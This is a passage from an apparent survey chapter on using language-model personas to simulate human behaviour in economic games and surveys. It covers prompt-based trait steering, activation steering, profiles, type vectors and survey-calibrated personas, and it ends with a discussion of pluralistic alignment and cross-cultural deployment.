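The model has to infer how generous a person is from interviews and survey records. A researcher can convey this more directly by stating a trait in the prompt, describing how people played earlier games, or changing the model's internal activity.

Studies of these methods often treat two goals as one. *Steerability* is how much an instruction or intervention changes a model's behaviour, whether or not the result matches any real person. *Fidelity* is how closely the result matches a real person or population. If a model playing Wanjiru, a Kenyan teacher, gives away everything when the prompt rates her altruism 5 out of 5 and nothing when it rates her 1, the model is highly steerable. That result doesn't show whether any real Kenyan teacher plays like either version.

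### Traits stated in the prompt

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can be steered using the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of how readily people pursue their own gain at others' expense. They wrote five descriptions, from level 1 ("You rarely act in ways that harm others") to level 5 ("You ruthlessly pursue your own interests"), and gave them to 17 open-weight models in a €40 ultimatum game. The proposer chose between an even split and keeping €32, and the responder accepted or rejected an offer of €8.

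As the described selfishness rose, the models' share of fair offers fell from 91 to 17 percent. In a German study of about 2,000 human proposers, it fell from 90 to 34 percent as measured selfishness rose, so the models' drop was a third larger. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, tested on a smaller scale, made only fair offers at selfishness levels 1 and 2 and none from level 3 up. These two models were very easy to steer but unrealistic, because real people with the same selfishness score still differ from one another.

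The descriptions had little effect on the responders' decisions. On average, the models accepted the €8 in 69 percent of cases at level 1, 92 percent at level 3 and 75 percent at level 5. The assigned level explained 4 percent of the variance in responses, compared with 37 percent in offers. The human acceptance rate changed by 76 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels. Ferraz and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of that change. Their introduction describes selfish people as more willing to accept unfair offers, but their results show them as less willing.

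The models' explanations changed even where their choices didn't. The word "fairness" appeared in 89 percent of explanations at level 1 and in 9 percent at level 5, and responders' explanations showed a similar trend.

Ferraz and colleagues suggest that a choice between €8 and nothing leaves little room for personality. The descriptions are also ambiguous for a responder, since a ruthless person might take the money or might reject it to hurt a greedy proposer. The researchers rewrote the descriptions for five models to spell out how each type would respond. This gave them more control over the models but made the match with humans worse. The correlation between selfishness and acceptance went from −0.29 to 0.46, compared with the −0.31 they give for humans, and all five models' acceptance rates moved further from the human ones.

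Steering also works in repeated games. The Big Five, psychology's standard description of personality, scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 fill in a Big Five questionnaire 20 times. All three averaged about 4.2 out of 5 or slightly more for agreeableness, compared with 3.7 for people. The models then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed strategies, with and without their own Big Five scores in the prompt.

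Showing the three models their questionnaire scores made them all more cooperative. This suggests that the questionnaire had not described how they already played, since an accurate description should have changed little. GPT-3.5 Turbo's cooperation rose significantly only against an opponent that always defected and one that moved at random, neither of which rewards cooperation. Sakai and colleagues then set one trait at a time to 1 or 5, and agreeableness affected cooperation most in all three models. The newer models were more selective about whom they cooperated with. The study had no human players, so it measures only how steerable the models are.

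### Self-descriptions and behaviour

Questionnaires are easier to run than games, so a tester might check a persona by having the model describe itself. This assumes that the model acts as it describes itself. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by comparing self-descriptions with behaviour in 11 models. It used four tasks, none of them an economic game: a risky card game and tests of whether the model gives in to social pressure, whether it is honest about its own confidence, and whether it shows implicit bias.

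Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07 on the first three tasks, even when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. Questions about planned behaviour in the specific task predicted behaviour much better, with an average correlation of 0.40 on those three tasks, about what studies of people find. But the model's earlier answers were still in the conversation during the task, so it may have just stayed consistent with them. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation fell sharply for social pressure but remained for implicit bias, where behaviour was stable anyway.

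Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions more consistent across conversations, but it did not make their behaviour match those descriptions. A simulated altruist may therefore score high on an altruism questionnaire and still play as the model would without a persona, so its behaviour has to be tested in a game.

### Building and applying an activation vector

*Activation steering* changes a model's internal activity instead of its prompt, as the control vectors in the Federal Reserve study did. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from 2024 with 28 layers, in five steps:

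1. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as giving to charity and helping coworkers.
2. They collected answers to each dilemma under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it, 500 answers in all.
3. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer's altruism from 0 to 100. They kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other answer scored less.
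4. They ran each remaining answer through Qwen and averaged the activations over all its tokens, separately for each layer.
5. They subtracted the non-altruistic activations from the altruistic ones in each pair, and averaged these differences over all pairs.

If *Pᵢ* and *Nᵢ* are the averaged activations for the two answers in pair *i*, and there are *n* pairs, the vector is

*x* = (1/*n*) Σ (*Pᵢ* − *Nᵢ*).

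Sun and Zhang applied the vector *x* by adding β*x* to the activations at layer 20 while the model wrote its answer. This β sets the strength of the steering and is unrelated to the Fehr-Schmidt β. Suppose each layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for altruistic answers and (1, 2) for non-altruistic ones. The vector would be (2, −1), and a β of 1 would change activations of (2, 2) to (4, 1). A negative β shifts the activations in the opposite direction.

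Without steering, Qwen gave away an average of $15 out of $100 in the dictator game. Steered toward altruism at a β of 3, it gave $55. Steering away from altruism had a much smaller effect. Offers fell slightly as β dropped to −2, then began to rise as it dropped further. This model may therefore not represent altruism and selfishness as opposite ends of a single scale, although Cook and colleagues' control vector both raised and lowered offers in other models. At extreme strengths, Qwen's answers became repetitive, contradicted their own reasoning or switched between English and Chinese.

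Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector in the same way. With stronger steering, GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's answers as more forgiving in every game, but the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust, punishment and partner-choice games. Someone who judged the vector only by the explanations would have thought it worked. After a betrayal in the trust game, the strongly steered model wrote about gradually rebuilding confidence and favoured cautiously sending about $30. The unsteered model was more inclined to sympathize with the other player and stress what it could gain by investing.

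A third vector, for expecting *other* players to be altruistic, moved the model's predictions about others more than the altruism vector did. This could help separate altruism from fear of rejection in ultimatum game offers.

Building these vectors used no data from real people, and the vectors recover neither individuals nor a population's distribution. Someone could tune β to make the average gift match the roughly 20 percent that people give, but the spread of gifts could still be wrong.

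### Measured traits in the ultimatum game

Building personas that are faithful to real people requires measurements of those people. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) used Econographics, a dataset of 1,000 Americans who completed a survey with money at stake. It scores each person on 21 measures, including altruism, trust, willingness to punish and dislike of having less than others. Each persona contained one person's 21 scores, along with their age, gender, country and result on a short reasoning test.

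The researchers had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro play the ultimatum game as all 1,000 personas, then compared the results with a separate set of human games. Personas with all 21 scores reduced the Wasserstein distance from human play by 13 to 23 percent for offers and by 24 to 69 percent for responses, relative to no persona. For Gemini, a persona with only six of the scores worked better.

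Responders improved more than proposers here, whereas in the Dark Factor study the personas hardly changed responders' behavior. This is probably because several Econographics measures are about unfairness and punishment, so the persona contains something close to the responder's decision.

The baseline without personas is too easy to beat. Kitadai and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so 1,000 copies of the same proposer prompt could produce little variety. Adding almost any varied text to the prompts would have spread the offers out and might have brought them closer to the human distribution. Personas with irrelevant or shuffled traits would have been a fairer baseline.

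The method recovers part of a population's distribution in one familiar game. It can't show whether the personas recover individuals, because the trait data and the human game data come from different people.

### Behavioural profiles under new rules

Past choices are closer than trait scores to what a simulation has to predict. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, built profiles from records of real games and tested them on new players facing new rules. They used three kinds of game:

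- public goods games from the large experiment by Alsobay and colleagues
- bargaining games, in which three people trade chips whose values only the owner knows
- money-request games, in which two players each request an amount and earn a bonus if their requests are related in a certain way, such as one being exactly one less than the other

One language model read each record and scored the player from 0 to 10 on features drawn from earlier research, citing the moves that supported each score. It had 30 candidate features for public goods games, such as how sharply someone cuts their contributions after others free-ride. A second model played simulated games using these profiles. The researchers kept the feature that most improved the match with human results, and added others only if they improved it consistently. They then tested the chosen features on designs they had set aside.

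In the table, a score of 0 means no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 means as close as a second sample of people would typically be. The general personas come from three existing libraries of survey-based or synthetic descriptions, and the table shows whichever scored best.

| Game | No profile | Best general persona | One feature | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
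| Bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Money request | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

A single well-chosen feature did at least as well as the full profile. Plausible features could also increase the error, as describing how readily a player makes promises did in public goods games. A researcher therefore can't rely on common sense to choose what a persona includes, or assume that more detail helps.

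Profiles carried over poorly to other kinds of games. The leading money-request feature scored −68.0 when the researchers used it to simulate public goods games, far worse than using no profile. Most money-request players had made only one decision, so their profiles were based on little data. The bargaining profiles, which came from two games and a survey, did improve the money-request simulations.

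These scores describe populations, and in public goods games they measure how group earnings are distributed, not what each person contributes. For money requests, the match holds when the researchers pool designs with the same bonus rule, but simulations without profiles matched human choices better within each exact design. The profiles roughly reproduced the overall mix of requests but not how people respond to a particular change in payoffs. Na and colleagues did not try to predict individuals, since the profiles were based on different people from those who played the test games.

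### Type vectors and the individual player

*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) did test individuals. A *type vector* is a list of trait levels written as text in the prompt, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", and is not an activation vector. Altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust each have five levels, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 full combinations. The researchers had GPT-4.1 play ten roles in classic games with each combination, then searched for the combinations that best matched people's choices.

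The human data are 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people on MobLab, mostly in classrooms and often without real payments. To model whole populations, Jackson and colleagues mixed different types in whatever proportions best fitted each game. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough to reproduce most of the human distributions closely, although this is a fit to known results rather than a prediction. Surprisingly, the best three did not include altruism or fairness, so the researchers warn against reading the trait names literally.

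The researchers assigned each of 1,734 people who had played at least five roles the single trait that best matched their choices. The median error was 28.8 percent of the available range with no trait and 13.2 percent with one. Some of this improvement comes from searching through many options. The best-fitting irrelevant trait, such as how much milk someone takes in coffee, also improved the match substantially, though adding more irrelevant traits helped little.

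The held-out test is more informative. The researchers hid one of a person's games, chose the person's type from the remaining games, and had GPT-4.1 predict the hidden choice. They compared its predictions with those of decision trees trained on how other people had played the hidden game. On average, the type vectors' error was 1.11 times that of the trees. The ratio was 1.43 for guessing a random person's choice and 1.73 for choosing completely at random.

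A random person's choice is a weak baseline, though. If choices are roughly bell-shaped, guessing the median for everyone produces 71 percent (1/√2) of the error of a random draw. On this scale that would be about 1.01, which is better than the type vectors' 1.11. Real choices cluster at round numbers and at the extremes, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The 1.11 is also somewhat optimistic because it is based on whichever number of traits worked best for each hidden game.

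Type vectors therefore recover population distributions well after fitting, but they haven't been shown to recover individuals. The researchers could test this by comparing the predictions with each game's median and correlating the predictions with people's actual choices. The method also needs a lot of data from each person, which in this test meant at least four decisions from other games.

Traits seem to affect newer models' choices much as they affect GPT-4.1's. In Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna), the pattern of which traits affected which choices correlated between 0.83 and 0.88 with GPT-4.1's. This is evidence that traits can steer these models, but Jackson and colleagues did the matching to people only with GPT-4.1.

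### Personas with stable quirks

The remaining two methods use surveys rather than games. The first addresses the problem that a persona's answers are too consistent with one another, which Suchecki and Florès also found in their European personas. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models demographic personas that included party and ideology. On three American political surveys, the personas' answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's. The correlations were most inflated in the newest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which they tested in October 2026.

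Raising the temperature or adding a backstory weakens these correlations, but it does so by making each persona answer more randomly. With Qwen3.8-27B, personas altered in such ways had only 33 to 59 percent of the consistency that real people showed when asked again. Bang and colleagues wanted personas that differ from one another and stay the same from one day to the next, so they added four steps:

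1. They drew a random level of political engagement for each persona, the importance of six values, and departures from its party's usual position on each issue. Less engaged personas departed more often.
2. They put these in the prompt as sentences and read off the model's probability for each answer.
3. They sharpened the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/0.15 and rescaling them to add up to 1. A 60–40 split becomes about 94–6, so the persona nearly always gives the same answer.
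4. They shifted the answers to match published totals for the whole population and for each party.

The researchers chose the settings on half of one survey, then tested the method on the other half, on two more surveys and on a second model, Gemma 4. The baselines included plain demographics, backstories and instructions to be diverse, and each could use the same adjustments. The error measures how far the simulated correlations between questions are from the human ones. On the first survey with Qwen, when every method was about equally consistent, the new personas had an error of 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 for a second sample of people. The new personas had the lowest error of any method in all six combinations of survey and model. The researchers couldn't use sharpening on GPT-6.1 Sol because its probabilities aren't available. On that model, the new personas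 had a higher error than one alternative (2.22 against 1.91) when the researchers matched answers to party totals.

This method recovers more of a population's distribution than the others because it also reproduces which answers tend to come from the same person. It can't recover individuals, since it draws their quirks at random. Bang and colleagues used individual answers to choose the settings, but applying the method to another survey requires only published totals. The same approach might work for games if each simulated player were given a random but lasting departure from their country's average generosity, but nobody seems to have tried it.

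### Values taken from a national survey

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* builds personas from real people's values instead of random ones. The researchers took people's answers to the ten World Values Survey questions that place countries on a standard cultural map, and turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". Each persona consists of one respondent's ten sentences. Twelve models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, answered 35 other questions from the survey as people from ten countries, and the researchers averaged the answers by country.

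The baselines were a typical human, a typical person from the country, and a demographic persona. Value personas came closest to the real national averages for most combinations of model and country. Their advantage over the baselines was largest in countries that the models otherwise represented poorly, such as Ghana. Personas worked better when each sentence was worded to discourage broader inferences, for instance by making clear that someone who opposes homosexuality isn't necessarily conservative about everything else. This suggests that models stereotype partly by extending one fact to unrelated questions.

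The answers still varied too little, so the researchers calibrated them. If *pₖ* is the probability of answer *k* and *rₖ* is its position on the scale, the new probability is proportional to

*pₖ*^(1/*T*) · exp(β*rₖ*).

*T* works like the sampling temperature, and raising it tends to pull the average answer towards the middle of the scale. The researchers then choose β, which here tilts the answers towards one end, to restore the original average. For each question, they set *T* using the human answers to the other questions. After calibration, the spread of answers was much closer to the human spread.

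Value personas thus recover national averages and, after calibration, much of the spread, but they need individual survey answers from each country. The researchers evaluated only populations, although they could have compared each persona with its own respondent, who had also answered the test questions.

### Choosing what to condition on

A practical rule is to use the information closest to the decision being simulated, and to steer the model only when the aim is to change behaviour rather than reproduce it.

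| Information | When to use it | Failure to check for |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Rough group comparisons, when nothing better is available | Exaggerated group differences and too little variety within groups |
| Stated values | Opinions in a population whose values a survey has measured | One value spreading to unrelated answers; opinions standing in for costly choices |
| Past choices | The same kind of game under new rules, or one person's next decision | Carrying a habit into a different game; treating one noisy choice as a lasting trait |
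| Steering by trait or vector | Experiments on what happens if players are more or less generous | Explanations that change without the choices; extreme types that match nobody |

To predict how much a person will give in a dictator game, a researcher should look first at that person's choices in similar games, then at their stated values, and last at their age and country. If no such choices are available, strengthening the model's altruism vector doesn't replace them, because someone still has to decide how altruistic the person is.

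Before relying on any of these, the researcher should hold back at least one decision by each person. The persona should predict that decision better than both the median human choice and a persona given the details of someone else in the same group. If it beats neither, the median is at least as accurate and doesn't require running a model.

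## What the results mean for pluralistic alignment

Developers usually fit an assistant to one averaged model of what its human raters prefer, which treats disagreement among the raters as noise. *Pluralistic alignment* instead means designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it. An *Overton pluralistic* model, named after the range of policies that the public finds acceptable (the Overton window), presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from a specified perspective. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

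### One dilemma, three kinds of answer

Suppose a friend gives Wanjiru, the Kenyan teacher, a raffle ticket that wins 1,000 dollars, and she asks an assistant how much to share with him. In an invented survey of Kenyans, 70 percent say she should give him half, 20 percent say 100 dollars, and 10 percent say she should give him nothing.

An Overton pluralistic assistant explains all three answers in one reply. A steerable assistant works from Wanjiru's own view. If she says that a gift creates no debt, it helps her keep the money politely, and if she says that friends share their luck, it suggests sharing half. A distributionally pluralistic assistant gives her a single answer, but over 1,000 conversations it recommends half about 700 times, 100 dollars about 200 times and nothing about 100 times, so the advice she gets depends on chance. Sorensen and colleagues see distribution matching as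 mainly useful for simulating populations and piloting surveys, where nobody acts on a single answer.

Each form needs its own kind of evidence. For a range of answers, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) proposes two measures. *Coverage* is the share of the views people support that the reply includes, and *validity* is the share of the reply's views that people support. A reply that lists half, 100 dollars and burning the money scores two thirds on both. Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable. Requiring 15 percent support would drop "nothing" from Wanjiru's list, while requiring none would treat fringe views the same as common ones.

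Steering succeeds only if the answer follows from the specified perspective, and a change in the answer doesn't establish that. If the perspective is a preference that Wanjiru has stated, she can check the reply herself. If it is "a Kenyan teacher", the reply can only be checked against answers from Kenyan teachers. The models that Horton and colleagues tested did almost exactly what a one-line preference implied, whereas personas built from the Global Preference Survey got many country differences wrong. Even a correct answer may not follow from the specified perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that, in one domain of organizational decisions, models were about equally accurate but differed greatly in how closely they followed the organization's policy.

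Distribution matching requires the right spread as well as the right mean, and a small overall error can hide a missing view, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. A model that recommends half 70 percent of the time and 100 dollars 30 percent of the time misplaces only a tenth of its answers, but it leaves out the view of one Kenyan in ten.

Success at one form therefore doesn't guarantee success at another. A model that matches the survey perfectly still shows Wanjiru only one of the three views, and a model that always lists all three may still be wrong about how common each one is. Wu and Bodhwani also give an example of a model that matches a whole population but fails completely at steering. Half the population favours an option by 80 to 20, and the other half opposes it by the same margin. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences matches the overall 50–50 split exactly but is 60 points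 off for each group.

Researchers have tested the three forms unevenly. Among 29 studies that specify both a goal and a human population to compare with, Wu and Bodhwani count 18 tests of distribution matching, 16 of steering and only four of presenting a range of views. None of those four covers a particular country or subgroup.

### Community Alignment

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* to find out how much of people's disagreement is covered by language models. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and chose among four replies to each. Three replies differed in values, one at each end of a scale and one in the middle. The fourth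 was Llama 3.3 70B's ordinary reply.

The analysis uses two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and diversity. People within each country differed widely on both scales, while the five countries looked similar to one another.

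Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41 percent of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales.

The 41 percent figure doesn't measure how many people are happy with what models write. Participants chose Llama's ordinary reply 35 percent of the time in India and 61 percent in the United States, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The main analysis excludes these choices because the ordinary reply usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, which often gave that side two options. Including them shifts people's scores towards self-expression, though many people in every country still lean towards survival values.

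The individual scores also rest on few choices. About 70 percent of the requests concerned these two scales, so each person saw roughly seven requests per scale, and the average American had fewer than three left after the exclusion. With so few choices, people who picked at random among three replies would also have scores spread widely around the middle, so part of the variation within countries is probably noise. Each model's score averages over all the requests, which makes the models look more uniform than the people even if both are equally varied. The models' shared lean is therefore stronger evidence of narrow coverage than their tight clustering is.

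This lean matters for training because developers learn what people prefer by showing them several replies to the same prompt, which they usually generate independently. If every reply to a bereaved user is secular, a rater who would have preferred a religious one can't express that preference. In sets of four replies, the models included one expressing traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30 percent of the time.

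Zhang and colleagues propose *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by asking one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the two figures to 60 and 53 percent.

They then trained two Llama models towards each end of both scales, using four standard methods. With one of these methods, Llama 3.1 8B beat its original version on traditional values in 49 percent of comparisons when the candidate replies came from a single model, 56 percent when they came from 21 models, and 81 percent with the new sampling. The new sampling gave the best result in 31 of 32 combinations of model, method and value. GPT-4o chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn a preference once the options include it, but not that people like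 the trained models better.

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built this way, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same text. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, which should help separate stable preferences from noise. The annotators needed some English and tended to be well educated, and even the balanced subsets match their countries only on age, gender and ethnicity. Choosing between chatbot replies differs from giving up money, so the dataset doesn't measure social preferences the way games do.

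### What people ask for in their own words

A comparison between replies can't show why someone chose one. In PRISM, an earlier dataset, 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries also described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted these descriptions by the values they mention.

Truthfulness was the most requested value, at 49 percent, and no other value reached 25 percent. But people who asked for truth differed in whether they wanted expert sources, all sides of an issue, or unpopular views that they thought models suppress. Other requests directly contradicted each other. Of the 15 percent who mentioned how human an AI should seem, 57 percent wanted it to be human-like and 33 percent did not. Of the 11 percent who mentioned guardrails, 65 percent were in favour and 23 percent were against.

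These percentages are rough because two human coders agreed only moderately on which values a description contained, and people writing off the top of their heads may omit what they take for granted. The form of the requests is more informative, because many people distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do if asked, as in "never sound human, unless otherwise asked". People can't express such a condition by choosing between two replies, but a steerable model could follow it.

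About 12 percent asked for customization, which roughly corresponds to steering, and 10 percent asked for diverse sources or viewpoints, which roughly corresponds to presenting a range. None of the study's categories corresponds to matching a population's distribution. This makes sense, since someone who wants help has little use for a single answer sampled from a population's views.

### Training models on group preferences

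Several training methods each aim at one of these goals. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, which has several language models work together, and Group Preference Optimization, which adapts a model to a group using a few examples of that group's preferences. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views.

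*PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used Community Alignment to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries. For every comparison in the data, a second model explained why a person with the annotator's demographics might have made that choice, based on personality, culture, values, morality and beliefs about the world. The country models learned to predict choices with these explanations as context. Dey and colleagues then compared the models' answers with human data on personality, cultural norms, values and morality. The country models scored 8.59 percent higher on average than the best alternative, Gemini 2.5 Flash with demographic prompts. The gain ranged from 2 percent for France to 14 percent for India.

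The explanations helped, since leaving them out lowered the overall score in all five countries. But a model guessed them from demographics, so they could teach the country models the same stereotypes that demographic personas produce. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that using a single model per country obscures regional, linguistic and economic differences. This limitation is serious given their training data, because Zhang and colleagues found that preferences differed widely within the five countries and hardly at all between them.

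### When personas replace people

Collecting preferences from thousands of people is expensive, so some researchers simulate them instead. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes *PERSONA*, a dataset containing feedback from 1,500 synthetic users. Other researchers have personas debate a policy in place of citizens.

The danger comes from how little personas vary within a group. Suppose a developer simulates 100 Kenyans to find out how an assistant should answer Wanjiru, and every persona gives the most common answer. The developer would see unanimous support for giving half, although 30 percent of real Kenyans disagree. Simulating 10,000 Kenyans would only make the false consensus look more certain. In a debate, a panel of six randomly chosen Kenyans has a 47 percent chance of including at least one of the 10 percent who think Wanjiru owes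 nothing (1 − 0.9⁶), while the simulated panel has no chance. A model trained on such data sees no examples of the minority view. Balancing the personas demographically doesn't help, because people with the missing views belong to the same groups as everyone else.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a recent model, GPT-6 Sol, by comparing 640 Korean personas with national surveys. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people. The personas got the direction of differences between groups right in only 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

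Debate didn't correct these errors. When six personas argued for three rounds, 35 to 50 percent of them changed sides. But in five of the six models that Jang and colleagues tested, the groups reached nearly the same final positions when each persona could see only its own contributions, which suggests that persuasion had little effect on the outcome. Personas built from the records of 498 respondents to a 2017 South Korean poll on nuclear reactors also failed to reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

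Better models might fix the accuracy problem, but they wouldn't give people a say in how they are represented. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that people have political standing as well as opinions, so they must be able to correct how a system represents them and contest the weight it gives them. A persona can't do this for them. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) similarly warns that simulated research can create an illusion of involvement while silencing the people affected.

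Defenders of simulation can reply that it is still useful for drafting and piloting. Jang and colleagues found that personas nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave over the course of a debate, and that most gave reasons for both sides. The researchers suggest using such debates to bring out arguments, not to represent the public. *Justice After Identity* also accepts personas as a way to anticipate objections. *AGORA* (2026) uses simulated debates about public transport to test how much the setup affects the outcome, and explicitly doesn't aim for realistic behaviour.

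This reply holds as long as real people make the choices afterwards. If a persona raises an objection that nobody holds, the drafters waste a little time. If it misses one that people do hold, participants can still add it, provided the final questionnaire lets them write their own answers. Community Alignment already divides the work this way, with a model writing the varied responses and people choosing among them. The reply fails if the drafters use the pilot to decide which groups to consult or which options to drop, because the minority missing from the pilot then never gets a chance to object.

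### Whether a model should mirror spite

The argument so far has assumed that a model should reflect people's actual preferences. Antisocial punishment, in which people pay to fine others who contributed at least as much as they did, is a hard case for that assumption. Suppose farmers who share an irrigation canal ask an assistant to propose fines. Most did five days of maintenance and one did ten, and several want to fine her for making them look lazy. Should the assistant propose that fine?

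One position is that the model should mirror the farmers. A developer who filters out preferences it dislikes replaces them with its own, and may misjudge them as an outsider, since what looks like spite may be revenge for an earlier fine. Mirroring is clearly right for forecasts, because a simulation without antisocial punishment would wrongly predict that fines raised students' contributions in every city that Herrmann and colleagues studied.

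But predicting a fine has a descriptive target (what people do), while proposing one has a normative target (what the assistant ought to do). The woman who worked ten days would be harmed by an assistant that confused the two. In the student experiments, a fine also cost the punisher, so it directly reduced the group's total. Sorensen and colleagues concede that distribution matching reproduces harmful views in proportion to their popularity. They suggest limiting it to reasonable answers, which means the model would no longer purely mirror people's views. People's choices don't always reflect what they want, either. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found two in which the user picked the reply with the most factual errors.

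A second position starts from shared principles. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale agree with the philosopher Iason Gabriel that alignment is a political problem, and that a fair and democratic process should identify the principles. They also discuss "personalisation within bounds", which lets users adapt a model as they like unless this breaks a community's rules. The farmers' assistant could then follow each farmer's wishes about his own money but refuse to fine someone who had broken no rule. But people can agree on a principle and disagree about what it means, as PRISM's participants did about truth. All the farmers might accept "fine only those who break the rules" and still argue over whether outdoing one's neighbours breaks a rule.

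The third position is to combine the farmers' preferences by an explicit rule, which is the subject of *social choice* theory. Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury" whose members each assign a utility *uᵢ* to an outcome. A welfare function then combines the *n* utilities:

*w* = ((1/*n*) Σ *uᵢ*^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

Here α sets how much inequality between the members counts, and is unrelated to the Fehr-Schmidt α. At 0 the function is the plain average, at 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit only the worst-off member matters. Take three farmers and two possible rules, with invented utilities:

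| Rule | Utilities | α = 0 | α = 1 | α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine anyone | 9, 9, 1 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Fine only those who skip work | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |

The plain average favours letting the farmers fine anyone, and so would a majority vote. The other two settings protect the hard worker. The mathematics makes the trade-off visible, but someone still has to choose α. The calculation also depends on assuming that one farmer's 9 means the same as another's, and that the pleasure of fining a neighbour counts as much as any other benefit. Excluding that pleasure would be reasonable, but it would mean applying a principle before counting any preferences.

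Social choice can therefore settle what shared principles leave open, but it can't replace them. For the canal, the most defensible order is to rule out fines on people who did their share, then let the farmers choose among the remaining rules by a method they have accepted. Wu and Bodhwani add that a rule with broad support, or one that helps the worst-off, doesn't record the disagreement behind it, so the assistant should also report how many farmers objected and why. That requires asking the farmers themselves, since simulated ones would probably agree with each other too much.

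## Deploying one model in many cultures

A developer who releases one model in dozens of countries can't ask everyone it will affect what they consider fair, the way a village can ask all its farmers how to share an irrigation canal. Many small questions of fairness are then settled by the model's default, for people who never said what they wanted. How much damage a wrong default does depends on whether the model is advising a user, negotiating for one or judging somebody else.

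### Advising on a split or a dispute

Suppose two brothers inherit a shop, and the younger one asks an assistant how to divide it. The assistant suggests equal halves, but the family believes the brother who looked after their parents deserves more. Following the advice could start a quarrel, but the younger brother can ignore it. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three with different kinds of AI help, and those with an AI adviser often changed or ignored its proposals. This probably cost them money, because the AI's proposals created larger joint gains than their own. But the same habit protects people from advice that doesn't fit their situation.

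The protection is weakest when users don't know what is customary, or when custom conflicts with what they want. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how six models choose between custom and preference in 318,720 variations of everyday scenarios. In one, a guest in Ukraine wants to leave some food, but it is polite there to finish the meal. On the larger part of the benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B sided with the preference 34 percent of the time and Mistral 7B less than 1 percent, so the developer's choice of model can matter more than who the user is.

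The models sided with the preference more often in Western and Latin American settings than in South Asian or Middle Eastern ones. They also gave people less latitude in their own country than they gave foreigners. But when Borah and colleagues put 63 of the scenarios to 200 people in five countries, respondents agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country, where the models were stricter.

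The human answers also show how a default set by country could go wrong. Individualism is a published score of how much a culture stresses personal choice.

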